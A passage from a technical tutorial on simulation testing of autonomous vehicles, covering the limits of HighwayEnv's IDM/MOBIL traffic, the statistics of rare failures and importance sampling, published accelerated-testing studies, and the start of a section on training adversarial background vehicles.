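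In the default traffic, only the last two rows apply. The program draws starting speeds between 21 and 24 m/s (70% to 80% of the 30 m/s limit), and Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* sets each vehicle's desired speed to its starting speed. Vehicles in the same lane start about 84 metres apart on average, so the typical gap in the ego vehicle's lane is too short for another vehicle to move into.

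Cars can come closer if the ego vehicle drives more slowly. When it travels at a steady 20 m/s, a car travelling at 24 m/s can move in from about 36 metres, but that car is already pulling away.

Choosing a more aggressive driver type makes little difference. HighwayEnv's `AggressiveVehicle` has the same braking limit and a longer time gap of 2.5 seconds. With its built-in settings, a car at 25 m/s still will not cut in less than about 81 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s.

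Under MOBIL, no vehicle can cut in ahead of an ego vehicle that has no desired speed. According to Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action*, this applies to any driving policy that controls the throttle and steering directly, because only policies that use built-in commands, such as "faster" or "change to the left lane", get a vehicle with a desired speed.

Roads made of several connected segments, such as merges and roundabouts, are an exception. Before version 1.12, the lane-change rule could not detect vehicles across a segment boundary, so a car near a boundary could cut in dangerously close. Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* explains that environments with names ending in "v0" keep the old behaviour so that earlier results remain reproducible. A failure near a boundary in `merge-v0` may therefore be due to this fault. The straight motorway has only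 one segment, so it is not affected.

### What can still go wrong

Crashes still happen in HighwayEnv's randomised traffic, but the ego vehicle causes most of them. When its policy selects a lane change, the simulator checks that the lane is within reach but not whether another vehicle is already there. The built-in speed control also does not adjust for the vehicle ahead, so an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s will hit a car ahead of it travelling at 22 m/s unless the policy makes it slow down or change lanes.

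The starting positions limit the test further. The program places the ego vehicle first and then puts each new vehicle 18 to 24 metres ahead of the last one, in a random lane. All 50 background vehicles therefore start ahead of the ego vehicle, spread over about a kilometre, and none can approach from behind until the ego vehicle has overtaken it. An ego vehicle that holds 30 m/s passes about 14 of them in 40 seconds. One that drives at 20 m/s falls behind the traffic and can finish with a perfect safety record without having interacted with another vehicle.

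The starting state is easy to handle. At worst, the first car is in the ego vehicle's lane, 13 metres ahead of its bumper and 4 m/s slower, and the ego vehicle can avoid hitting it by braking steadily at 0.6 m/s².

Two vehicles can also enter the same gap. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the first lane, a background car is in the third, and both decide to move into the second. The neighbour search in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road* finds only vehicles in the target lane or within a metre of it, so the background car's decision does not take the ego vehicle into account. A later check makes the background car turn back if another vehicle heading for the same lane is too close ahead, but not if that vehicle is behind or exactly alongside. The check also does not cover an ego vehicle with direct steering. This is one of the few ways a background car can get very close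 to the ego vehicle, and it happens only while the ego vehicle is changing lanes itself.

Rear-end collisions caused by the background traffic are rare for a similar reason. *Behavior Models*, from the documentation for another simulator, BARK, notes that IDM normally causes no collisions if the starting conditions are feasible. A background car may still hit the ego vehicle from behind if the ego vehicle pulls out sharply in front of it, because HighwayEnv caps IDM's braking at 6 m/s².

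### Random actions that cancel out

Driver models make some manoeuvres impossible. If a program instead picks a vehicle's action at random at every step, any sequence of actions is possible, but sustained manoeuvres hardly ever occur.

Suppose the program chooses among 17 equally likely commands at each step. One turns the steering a small increment left, one turns it the same amount right, and the other 15 do not affect the steering. On average, left and right cancel. Each step adds 2/17 to the variance of the total, so the typical net change after n steps, or standard deviation, is √(2n/17) increments.

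Random left and right steering commands mostly cancel out. After 100 steps, the typical net change is about 3.4 increments, against 100 for a vehicle that steers the same way throughout. Four times as many steps would only double the typical change. The chance of even 20 net increments to either side within 100 steps is below one in a million, and the chance of 100 left commands in a row is about 10⁻¹²³. More runs would help in theory, but nobody could run enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports this cancellation in CARLA, where a randomly controlled car drove mostly straight.

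Vehicles in this traffic almost never drift steadily across a lane marking for three seconds, as a distracted driver might. They constantly make small corrections, which can make the traffic look lively.

### What randomised speeds and lane changes leave out

If the program keeps something fixed and a failure needs a different value, that failure has probability zero.

Tests in HighwayEnv normally leave out sensor faults, because the driving policy receives a list of nearby vehicles with positions and speeds taken directly from the simulation. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) used such a list of five vehicles. The policy has no camera, so it cannot overlook a dark car at night or mistake a shadow for an obstacle, and the test covers only the decisions the vehicle makes from correct information.

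Rain, fog, ice and pedestrians are also missing. HighwayEnv can place obstacles on the road, but its default motorway has none, so the ego vehicle never meets a lost tyre or a fallen ladder. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that it lacks large trucks, motorcycles and bicycles. All its vehicles are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide unless the tester adds others.

Road layout can matter more than traffic. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of roadworks into simulated scenarios. Removing all moving road users from these scenarios improved the driving systems' scores and collision rates only modestly, so most of the difficulty came from the layout of the work zone. A tester who randomises vehicles on an ordinary straight road would not see these failures.

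Coordinated behaviour is usually improbable rather than impossible. If three cars around the ego vehicle each brake once, at independent random moments in a 40-second run, the chance that all three brake within the same half second is about one in 2,100. For five cars, it is about one in eight million.

Cars in IDM traffic respond to the ego vehicle only by keeping a safe distance or changing lanes when there is room. No draw of the parameters produces a driver who speeds up to stop the ego vehicle from overtaking, or who stays in its blind spot. Foretellix's commercial tool has similar gaps in its default behaviour. According to Foretellix's *driver collision behavior*, a background vehicle slows for an obstacle ahead but does not change lanes to avoid it, so the collision avoidance never produces a sudden swerve.

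Cars that give way so reliably can also hide faults. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) puts a driver that ignores every other vehicle into IDM traffic and into recorded traffic that does not react, to see whether the driver's good scores depend on other vehicles making way. A tester can do the same before trusting a low failure rate. If this driver rarely crashes, the traffic gives way too readily to test much.

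Some evidence suggests that this affects published results. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The driving systems' scores fell by different amounts, and their ranking changed.

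### Remedies and their costs

The least drastic remedy is to widen the parameter ranges. In the previous section's three-lane example, time gaps can be as short as 0.8 seconds, and some drivers can force others to brake at up to 5 m/s². With both values and HighwayEnv's defaults for the rest, a car at 25 m/s can move in about 41 metres ahead of a 30 m/s ego vehicle, instead of 91. Few drivers draw values near both extremes, so such cut-ins become possible but remain rare. Widening the ranges further also produces more runs with odd combinations, such as a driver who accelerates slowly but tailgates.

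Raising only the braking limit gets no closer than this at any realistic value. With the other defaults unchanged, a limit of 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can manage on a dry road, still forbids this cut-in below 41 metres. Permitting it at 20 metres would take a limit of about 41 m/s², which no car could achieve. It is better to replace the rule for a few vehicles, say one in 20, with one based on what the ego vehicle needs to avoid a crash:

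gap ≥ Δv·t + Δv² / (2b)

Here Δv is the closing speed, t the time before the ego vehicle starts to brake, and b its braking. With a closing speed of 5 m/s, a one-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², the ego vehicle can still avoid a car that cuts in with only 8 metres between the bumpers. However, the tester has invented the share of reckless drivers. Doubling that share will roughly double the number of close cut-ins, so the failure rate means little unless the tester also reports the share.

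CARLA users can also force a chosen vehicle to change lanes regardless of possible collisions. This makes any cut-in possible, including many in which no ego vehicle could avoid a crash.

Random actions cancel out less when each draw is held for longer. If the program in the steering example keeps each command for 20 steps, the typical net effect after 100 steps rises from 3.4 increments to about 15. But held steering soon becomes unrealistic. A car at 30 m/s that keeps a heading of five degrees to the road for two seconds moves 5 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane. Drawing whole manoeuvres, such as "move one lane left" or "brake at 4 m/s² for two seconds", gives the tester more control.

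*DriveZero* (2026) uses this approach for emergency braking when training a driving policy. At the start of a run, each vehicle in a narrow corridor ahead of the ego vehicle has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for braking. Five times a second, each candidate has a 5% chance of starting to brake, at up to 10 m/s², and once it starts, it brakes until it stops. Candidates start braking after about four seconds on average. With five vehicles in the corridor, about 14% of runs contain at least one candidate.

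Ordinary IDM traffic on an open motorway would hardly ever produce such a stop. But the stop is so severe that some of the resulting crashes would be due more to the braking limits than to the driving policy. From 30 m/s, a car braking at 10 m/s² stops in 45 metres, whereas an ego vehicle limited to 5 m/s², HighwayEnv's default for direct control, needs 90. To avoid a crash, it would have to follow at least 45 metres behind, plus whatever distance it covers before reacting.

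Learned traffic is the most ambitious way to produce the missing behaviour. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses background vehicles with aggressive, normal and cautious styles. The aggressive ones tailgate each other, and one weaves across the lane markings to get past a queue, which a vehicle driven by IDM and MOBIL would not do.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared background vehicles trained on recorded driving with IDM vehicles in eight-second simulations, with the same system driving the ego vehicle. On its measure of variety, recorded traffic scored 0.988, the learned traffic 0.987 and IDM 0.841. But 4.8% of the learned vehicles left the drivable area, against none of the IDM vehicles, and the learned vehicles collided with each other more often (0.44% against 0.17%). Recorded traffic had similar rates on the same measures, so some of this may come from errors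 in the maps or recordings.

Variety alone is a poor guide to realism, however. Another learned model in the same comparison scored 0.979, but 10% of its vehicles left the drivable area, and they collided with the ego vehicle almost six times as often as recorded traffic did. IDM traffic also collided with the ego vehicle more often than recorded traffic did (2.33% against 1.53%), which Peng and colleagues attribute to its slow reactions in complex situations. IDM can therefore leave out realistic dangers while adding artificial ones.

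### Checking what the traffic produced

A tester can check for missing behaviour with a few thousand runs and two plots. Each time a background vehicle cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, the program should record the bumper-to-bumper gap and the closing speed when the background vehicle's centre crosses the lane marking. The first plot shows each cut-in as a point, with the gap on one axis and the closing speed on the other. A line for a time to collision of two seconds and a curve for a required deceleration of 4 m/s² mark the dangerous region.

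The second plot shows the smallest gap and the shortest time to collision in each run, whether or not a cut-in caused them. Colouring the points by cause helps, because a gap that shrank when the ego vehicle changed lanes is not evidence of how it handles other drivers' mistakes.

In HighwayEnv's default traffic, with an ego vehicle that stays in its lane at 30 m/s, the first plot should have no points below a gap of roughly 85 metres. This is slightly less than the rule's limit because the ego vehicle keeps closing in while the other car changes lanes. The tester should then repeat the test with ten times as many runs. If the smallest gap keeps shrinking, closer cut-ins are possible but improbable. If the points still stop sharply at the same gap, a rule is probably preventing closer cut-ins, and the tester should look for it in the code.

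If recorded traffic from a similar road is available, the tester can plot its times to collision alongside the simulated ones. Peng and colleagues did this and calculated the difference between the two distributions, where zero means identical. IDM traffic scored 0.062 and their learned traffic scored 0.015. But this score depends mostly on ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all of the data, so traffic can score well and still contain no dangerous cut-ins.

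The empty part of the first plot shows which situations to stage by hand. To stage a cut-in 15 metres ahead at a closing speed of 5 m/s, the tester can place a car in the next lane, switch off its safety rule and make it change lanes.

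## How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

If randomised traffic can produce a failure, the number of runs needed to find it depends on how likely the failure is in each run. A failure that needs several ordinary events to coincide can take weeks of computing to find. The measured failure rate applies only to the tester's simulated traffic. Converting it into a crash rate for real roads requires data on how people drive and a way to weight the runs.

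### Seeing a failure at least once

As before, let p be the probability of a failure in each run, so that n independent runs produce at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that every run passes, has to equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

A failure that happens in one run out of 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs to find with 95% probability. In 1,000 runs, it happens once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't happen at all.

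Measuring how often a failure happens takes more runs than seeing it once. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the typical relative error of a measured rate as √((1 − p)/(np)), where p is the probability of failure in each run and n is the number of runs. For a rare failure, this is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Some studies of driving tests accept a looser standard, a 90% confidence interval of ±30% of the estimate, which takes about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 failures, or 30/p runs.

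| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs to measure the rate to within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

### When no run fails

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the probability of at least one failure in those runs would have been above 95%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about one in 1,000. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

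This limit applies only to the sampling distribution that produced the runs and to the version of the software tested. If an engineer repairs a fault after run 2,000, the count restarts from zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. The tester also has to count every run, since almost any long test contains a stretch without failures that looks impressive on its own.

Kalra and Paddock used the same kind of reasoning in 2016 to estimate how much road testing is needed, counting miles instead of runs. American traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an autonomous vehicle would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. O'Kelly and colleagues report Kalra and Paddock's range as hundreds of millions of miles and, in some cases, hundreds of billions. Finer comparisons, such as whether the vehicle is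 slightly safer than human drivers, require more miles because halving the margin of error takes four times as many. Waymo's total of nearly 200 million autonomous miles by February 2026 is close to the lower end of the range, but the company changed its software many times over those miles.

### A failure that needs four coincidences

In an invented example, the ego vehicle fails only if four things happen in the same run:

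- The slowest of the 18 vehicles in its lane is the one directly ahead (1/18).
- A car from the next lane cuts into the gap during one critical second of a 40-second run (1/40).
- That car's time gap falls in the shortest tenth of its range (1/10).
- Another vehicle blocks the lane on the other side (1/5).

None of these is remarkable alone. If they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

1/40 × 1/18 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/36,000

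It takes about 108,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure. At 30 seconds of computing per run, that is 900 hours, or more than five weeks on one machine. If the failure also required a fifth coincidence with a probability of 1/10, finding it with the same 95% chance would take just over a year.

In simulated traffic, such events are rarely fully independent. For instance, drivers behind a slow vehicle have a reason to change lanes, so cut-ins may be more common when a slow vehicle is directly ahead. The product of the events' probabilities is good enough for planning a test, but the tester should not report it as a measured rate.

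Staging part of the scenario removes most of the testing time. If the tester places the slowest vehicle directly ahead and makes the neighbouring car cut in at the critical second, only the last two conditions are left to chance. The failure then happens in one run out of 50, and 150 runs (75 minutes) give a 95% chance of seeing it. The tester can still recover the original rate of 1/36,000 by multiplying 1/50 by 1/720, the probability of the staged part. But staging works only if somebody already suspects that this combination is dangerous.

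### What a run costs

Thirty seconds per run is a moderate speed for a driving simulator. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports 43.9 million short runs, each covering 400 metres of motorway, in about 19 hours on 500 processor cores, or about 640 runs a second. Even if the runs in the coincidence example took three times as long, 108,000 of them would take less than ten minutes on the same cores.

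Batched simulators are fast because they advance many copies of the scenario together on a single machine, often on a graphics processor. If a batch of 1,000 runs takes the same 30 seconds as a single run, the tester still needs 108,000 runs, but they take 54 minutes instead of 900 hours.

The ego vehicle's software often limits how fast tests run. In the 19-hour test, IDM and MOBIL drove the ego vehicle, which takes very little computing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system designed for real vehicles. They needed about 936 hours on several cloud machines for 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, or about 16 minutes per lap. At this pace, 108,000 runs would take more than three years.

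Rendering camera images also slows testing. O'Kelly and colleagues found that simulations ran about 15 times slower when the ego vehicle drove using rendered images. One compromise is to search with a fast simulator and replay only the failures and near misses with the complete system, but this cannot reveal failures that begin in the sensors or in the software that interprets their data.

### Why the failure rate in a test is not a crash rate

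More computing makes the failure rate more precise, but it remains a rate for artificial traffic. Suppose a certain dangerous cut-in appears in 10% of test runs but in only one out of 10,000 comparable encounters on the road, and the ego vehicle fails in a fifth of them. The cut-in contributes

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

to the failure rate in the test, and

0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002

to the failure rate on the road. The test overstates this danger by a factor of 1,000.

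Randomised testing can also rank faults in the wrong order. Suppose traffic that slows gently appears in 1% of test runs and 10% of road encounters, and the ego vehicle fails in one in 1,000 of these cases. This fault causes 1/2,000 as many failures as the cut-in fault in the test, but five times as many on the road. An engineer who repairs the most frequent test failures first would start with the cut-in fault, which is less important on the road.

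To correct this, the tester needs to know how often each situation occurs on real roads. One source is naturalistic traffic, which is simulated so that behaviours occur as often as they do in reality. Feng and colleagues built theirs from recordings of instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used only dry, daytime motorway driving, which gave them about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. For each arrangement of nearby vehicles, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions (31 levels of acceleration, or a lane change to either side). The simulation then picks each background vehicle's next action at random, using those frequencies as probabilities.

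They also simulated IDM with parameters that other researchers had fitted to recordings from Virginia and Shanghai. The resulting speeds and gaps looked unnatural. They attributed this to the model's lack of randomness and flexibility, though they did not have the original recordings for a direct comparison. Fitting IDM's parameters to real driving may therefore not be enough to make the simulated traffic realistic.

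Naturalistic traffic makes the test relevant, but it also makes dangerous events rare, as they are on real roads. In 2,000 kilometres of it, neither of the two ego vehicles that Feng and colleagues tested crashed or met a cut-in less than 1.5 seconds ahead.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines frequent danger with realistic rates. The tester draws runs from traffic in which dangerous behaviour is common, then gives each run a weight that corrects for the exaggeration. If P(x) is the probability of run x in naturalistic traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, then

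w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a failure and 0 otherwise.

In the cut-in example, P is 0.0001 and q is 0.1, so each run with the cut-in has a weight of 0.001. Out of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 contain the cut-in and 200 of those end in failure. The weighted total is 0.2, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.00002, the correct failure rate on the road. If this is the only way the ego vehicle fails, about 1,500 weighted runs are enough to measure the rate to within 30%. The same precision would take 1.5 million runs in unweighted naturalistic traffic.

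In full traffic, a run contains many random decisions, and its weight is the product of all their ratios. The weight can be calculated only if the program records the natural and test probabilities of every action it draws.

### How the weights go wrong

The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every failure that natural traffic can. If a tester makes the dangerous cut-in happen in every run, the test misses all failures that occur without it. Weighting the runs cannot account for those failures, so the estimate is too low.

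An error in the estimate is harder to notice when the test can produce a failure but rarely does. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 natural runs but only once in 100,000 runs with the altered traffic. Each occurrence then has a weight of 100, the ratio of the two rates. A test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing the failure and leaving it out of the estimate. If the failure appears once, it adds 0.01 to the estimate, ten times its true share. The average over many such tests would be right, but the tester has only one. A simple check is to see how much of the weighted total comes from the run with the largest weight. If that run supplies half the total, the estimate is very unreliable.

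Long runs with many vehicles make this much worse. If 24 vehicles each make 40 decisions, and the ratio for each decision is either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the squared weights average 1.01⁹⁶⁰, or about 14,000. Although each adjustment is mild, 14,000 weighted runs then carry roughly as much information as one unweighted run. If the tester alters only ten of the 960 decisions, the average is 1.1 and about 10% of the information is lost.

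The natural probabilities may also be wrong. If the cut-in happens in one in 5,000 encounters instead of one in 10,000, the true rate is double the estimate. Ding and colleagues point out that more simulation reduces only the uncertainty from sampling, and that the uncertainty from the traffic model remains until somebody improves it. This is a serious limit for rare behaviour, because the situations that matter most have the fewest recordings.

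### Accelerated tests from 2018 to 2023

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a two-kilometre stretch of motorway with an ego vehicle and five background vehicles. They trained neural networks to imitate recorded drivers, then treated the vehicles' starting states and 404 of the network weights as random variables. The cross-entropy method repeatedly ran batches of simulations, picked out the most dangerous runs and shifted the sampling distribution towards them. In the resulting traffic, the background vehicles boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling this way produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary random sampling.

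This gain is modest, and the comparison counts only runs made after the learning had finished. For one ego vehicle, the learning took 500,000 runs, five times as many as the estimate itself. The average of each network weight could move by no more than 0.01, which kept the sampling weights under control but also limited how dangerous the drivers could become. The weighted results also did not always agree with ordinary sampling. For one definition of a dangerous event, the weighted estimate was 0.00108, while 1.3 million ordinary runs gave 0.00133. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, which could be chance but could also mean that the altered traffic missed some of the failures.

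Feng and colleagues (2021) address the problem of multiplying weights by altering very few of the vehicles' decisions. Once a second, their program scores each possible action of each background vehicle by multiplying the action's natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. Only the vehicle with the highest total score can then behave unnaturally, and only at that moment. The program draws that vehicle's action from the natural frequencies with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to the scores. Feng and colleagues call this a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

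In these tests, the program altered only about 1.7% of the nearby vehicles' actions. The setting ε also limits the effect of a bad score. Every natural action keeps at least a fraction ε of its natural probability, so the ratio of natural to altered probability for a single altered decision cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5.

For an ego vehicle driven by IDM and MOBIL, this cut the number of runs from 43.9 million to 87,400. For a second vehicle, trained by reinforcement learning (in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards), the number fell from 141 million to 23,200, a factor of about 6,000, according to the paper's text. But a table of averages in the paper lists between 2,270 and 9,400 runs for that vehicle, depending on ε, so the exact factor is unclear.

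The scores rely on an assumed model of how the ego vehicle will react, for which Feng and colleagues used IDM and MOBIL. If the real driving system has a fault in a situation that scores as harmless under this model, the traffic stays natural there. The estimate is still correct on average, but finding that fault takes as many runs as in naturalistic traffic. The acceleration factor therefore applies mainly to the kinds of failure that this model can predict.

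Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in a related task because nearly all of the simulated driving was uneventful. They therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data. In a two-lane test, this discarded 96% of the runs and 99.8% of the time steps.

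Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the curse of rarity as the problem that dangerous events are so infrequent, among so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about them. Their theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network. If one data point in 10ʳ is safety-critical and the others contribute nothing on average, then using all of the data makes the gradient's variance at least 10ʳ times as large as using only the critical points. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof needs a simplifying assumption that is most plausible early in training. The problem also gets worse as vehicles improve, since a safer vehicle produces fewer failures to learn from.

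The 2023 tests used the 30% standard of precision throughout:

| Test | Runs in naturalistic traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

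In the two-lane test, the ego vehicle crashed in about one run in 310 with the trained traffic and one in 6.3 million in naturalistic traffic. Treating the first figure as the crash rate in naturalistic traffic would overstate the danger by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash.

They also showed how training can distort the weights. In one experiment, the network learned from the traffic it was producing at the time. The raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate came out too low. This can happen because the reward penalises crashes with large weights, and training can reduce the penalty by making those crashes so rare that they drop out of the data. Collecting the training data from a separate, fixed distribution solved the problem.

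### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same kind of weighting from motorways to towns and adds a model of human error. At every step, each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. An optimisation then adjusts the probabilities of the various errors until the mix of crash types resembles police statistics.

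In the simulated test site, which has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan records. Because the simulation was calibrated to match crash statistics, this close agreement is less impressive, and it does not establish that the moments before each crash are realistic.

Autoware.Universe crashed about three times per 1,000 miles in this traffic, roughly 1,000 times as often as the human drivers. It received the positions of other road users directly, so none of these crashes came from faulty sensing. An earlier account of the simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Both papers report 936 hours of testing, so they may draw on some of the same runs, but the earlier paper counts about 6,000 runs and the later one 3,500. The ratio fell mostly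 because the human benchmark rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

At three crashes per 1,000 miles, importance sampling is hardly necessary, because about 10,000 miles in naturalistic traffic would be enough to measure the rate to within 30%. For a vehicle that drives as well as a person, the same precision would take about 10 million miles.

The test also exposed faults that nobody had looked for. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after receiving the report.

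Other methods make failures frequent without weighting them. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (Maqbool and Roßmann, 2023) varied the starting distance, relative speed and timing of a cut-in. It ran 64 combinations on a grid, then several batches of ten chosen by an algorithm, and fitted a distribution that concentrates on runs with a time to collision below one second. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) searched scenarios based on real crashes in China and found 84% of the safety-critical ones for Baidu's Apollo driving system, substantially more than random testing did. Like traffic trained purely to cause collisions, both methods are useful for collecting failures to repair but not for estimating a crash rate.

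### Tests with a few dozen runs

On a physical track, even a few hundred runs may be too many. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) considers budgets below 100 runs and uses fixed sets of 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins. It optimises the choice of scenarios and the weight of each result to make the estimated crash rate as accurate as possible across a range of model vehicles, from cautious to aggressive. Because the set is fixed, chance no longer affects which scenarios appear. But the limit on the error holds only if the real vehicle behaves like some mixture of the model vehicles, which a vehicle with a new kind of fault would not.

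The 2026 framework also includes a short test of this sort, in which Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, each repeated three times. If these had been random draws, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 8%. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim because they assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they place the cases closer together where the cut-in is harder to handle. The assumption seems reasonable for braking, where a slightly larger gap should make the task slightly easier. It would not have held for the roundabout fault, which depended on a narrow combination of positions.

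### How many kinds of failure remain

After a long test, the tester usually has a pile of failures and wants to know whether more runs would turn up anything new. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an approximate answer. The tester sorts the failures into failure modes and counts the modes that have appeared exactly once:

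chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

N is the total number of failures, and N₁ is the number whose mode has appeared only once.

Suppose 200 failures fall into 12 modes. Slow cut-ins account for 140 of them, five other modes account for 54, and six modes have one failure each. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is 6/200, or 3%. This works because a failure picked at random from the 200 has a 3% chance of being the only one of its mode, and so of being new to a tester who had seen the other 199.

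The estimate also helps with planning. If the ego vehicle fails in 2% of runs, a new kind of failure should appear in about 0.06% of them, or once in roughly 1,700 runs. At 30 seconds per run, finding one takes 14 hours of computing, which is probably worthwhile. At 16 minutes per run, it takes almost 19 days. The wait increases as the test goes on, because the common kinds of failure turn up early.

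Six is a small count, so the true chance could easily be half or double the estimate. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures. A tester who separates cut-ins by side and by speed will have more modes with a single failure, and therefore a higher estimate, so it is best to settle the categories before counting.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the same distribution. An adaptive search can easily produce twenty variations of one crash, which would make the test look more complete than it is. The estimate also covers only what this traffic can produce. In HighwayEnv's default traffic, N₁ could fall to zero even if the ego vehicle had never met a close cut-in.

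## Training other vehicles to cause failures

In randomised traffic, the ten-thousandth run is no more likely to cause a failure than the first, because the program draws both from the same distribution. Adversarial methods use the ego vehicle's behaviour in earlier runs to choose later ones. If the vehicle brakes late when a car cuts in from the left, later runs contain more cut-ins from the left. Many of these methods use reinforcement learning to train a background vehicle, usually called the adversary.

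### The training loop

Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, trained one adversary against one ego vehicle on a two-lane motorway in HighwayEnv. They first froze the ego vehicle's driving policy, so the ego vehicle drove as usual but learned nothing. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The program draws one of eight starting positions for the adversary around the ego vehicle, each with equal probability.
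2. The adversary's network receives the position, heading and speed of both vehicles and selects an action.
3. The simulator moves both vehicles and calculates a reward, which is higher if the adversary has approached or hit the ego vehicle.
4. The program adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run ends, and the next run begins with a new starting position.

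The adversary needs to observe only the ego vehicle's movements, so a tester can use the method on a system whose code they cannot read.

The update in step 4 has to credit actions that pay off later. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After each action, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, a collision earns a reward of 100 and nothing else earns any. After the first collision, the estimate for the last action before the impact rises towards 100. Later updates raise the estimate for the action before it towards 99, and the one before that towards 98. A lane change several decisions before the crash therefore gets a high value, although it earned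 no reward at the time. The program also stores past steps and reuses them, so one collision can contribute to many updates.

An adversary like this selects its own lane changes, so it can make the close cut-ins that MOBIL forbids.

In CRASH, by Kulkarni and colleagues, an adversary trained for 10 million steps crashed into an ego vehicle driven by IDM and MOBIL in 97% of runs, and into one driven by a learned policy in 90%. Unlike Feng and colleagues' trained traffic, CRASH has no sampling weights, so its 97% can't be converted into a crash rate for real roads.

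### What the reward has to contain

A general version of the reward has three terms:

reward = w₁ · closeness + w₂ · collision − w₃ · violation

Closeness rises as the adversary approaches the ego vehicle. Collision is 1 at the moment of impact and 0 otherwise. Violation covers implausible or illegal driving by the adversary, such as leaving the road or cutting in without enough room.

Without a reward for getting close to the ego vehicle, the adversary learns nothing from most runs. Kulkarni and colleagues tried rewarding only collisions. An adversary that always started behind the ego vehicle quickly learned to speed up and hit it from the rear, but learning slowed sharply when they added the other starting positions. They solved this by adding two reward terms based on time to collision, one along the road and one across it. Both were positive when the adversary approached the ego vehicle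 and negative when it moved away. The best weights they tried were 400 for a collision, 4 for approaching along the road and 1 for approaching across it.

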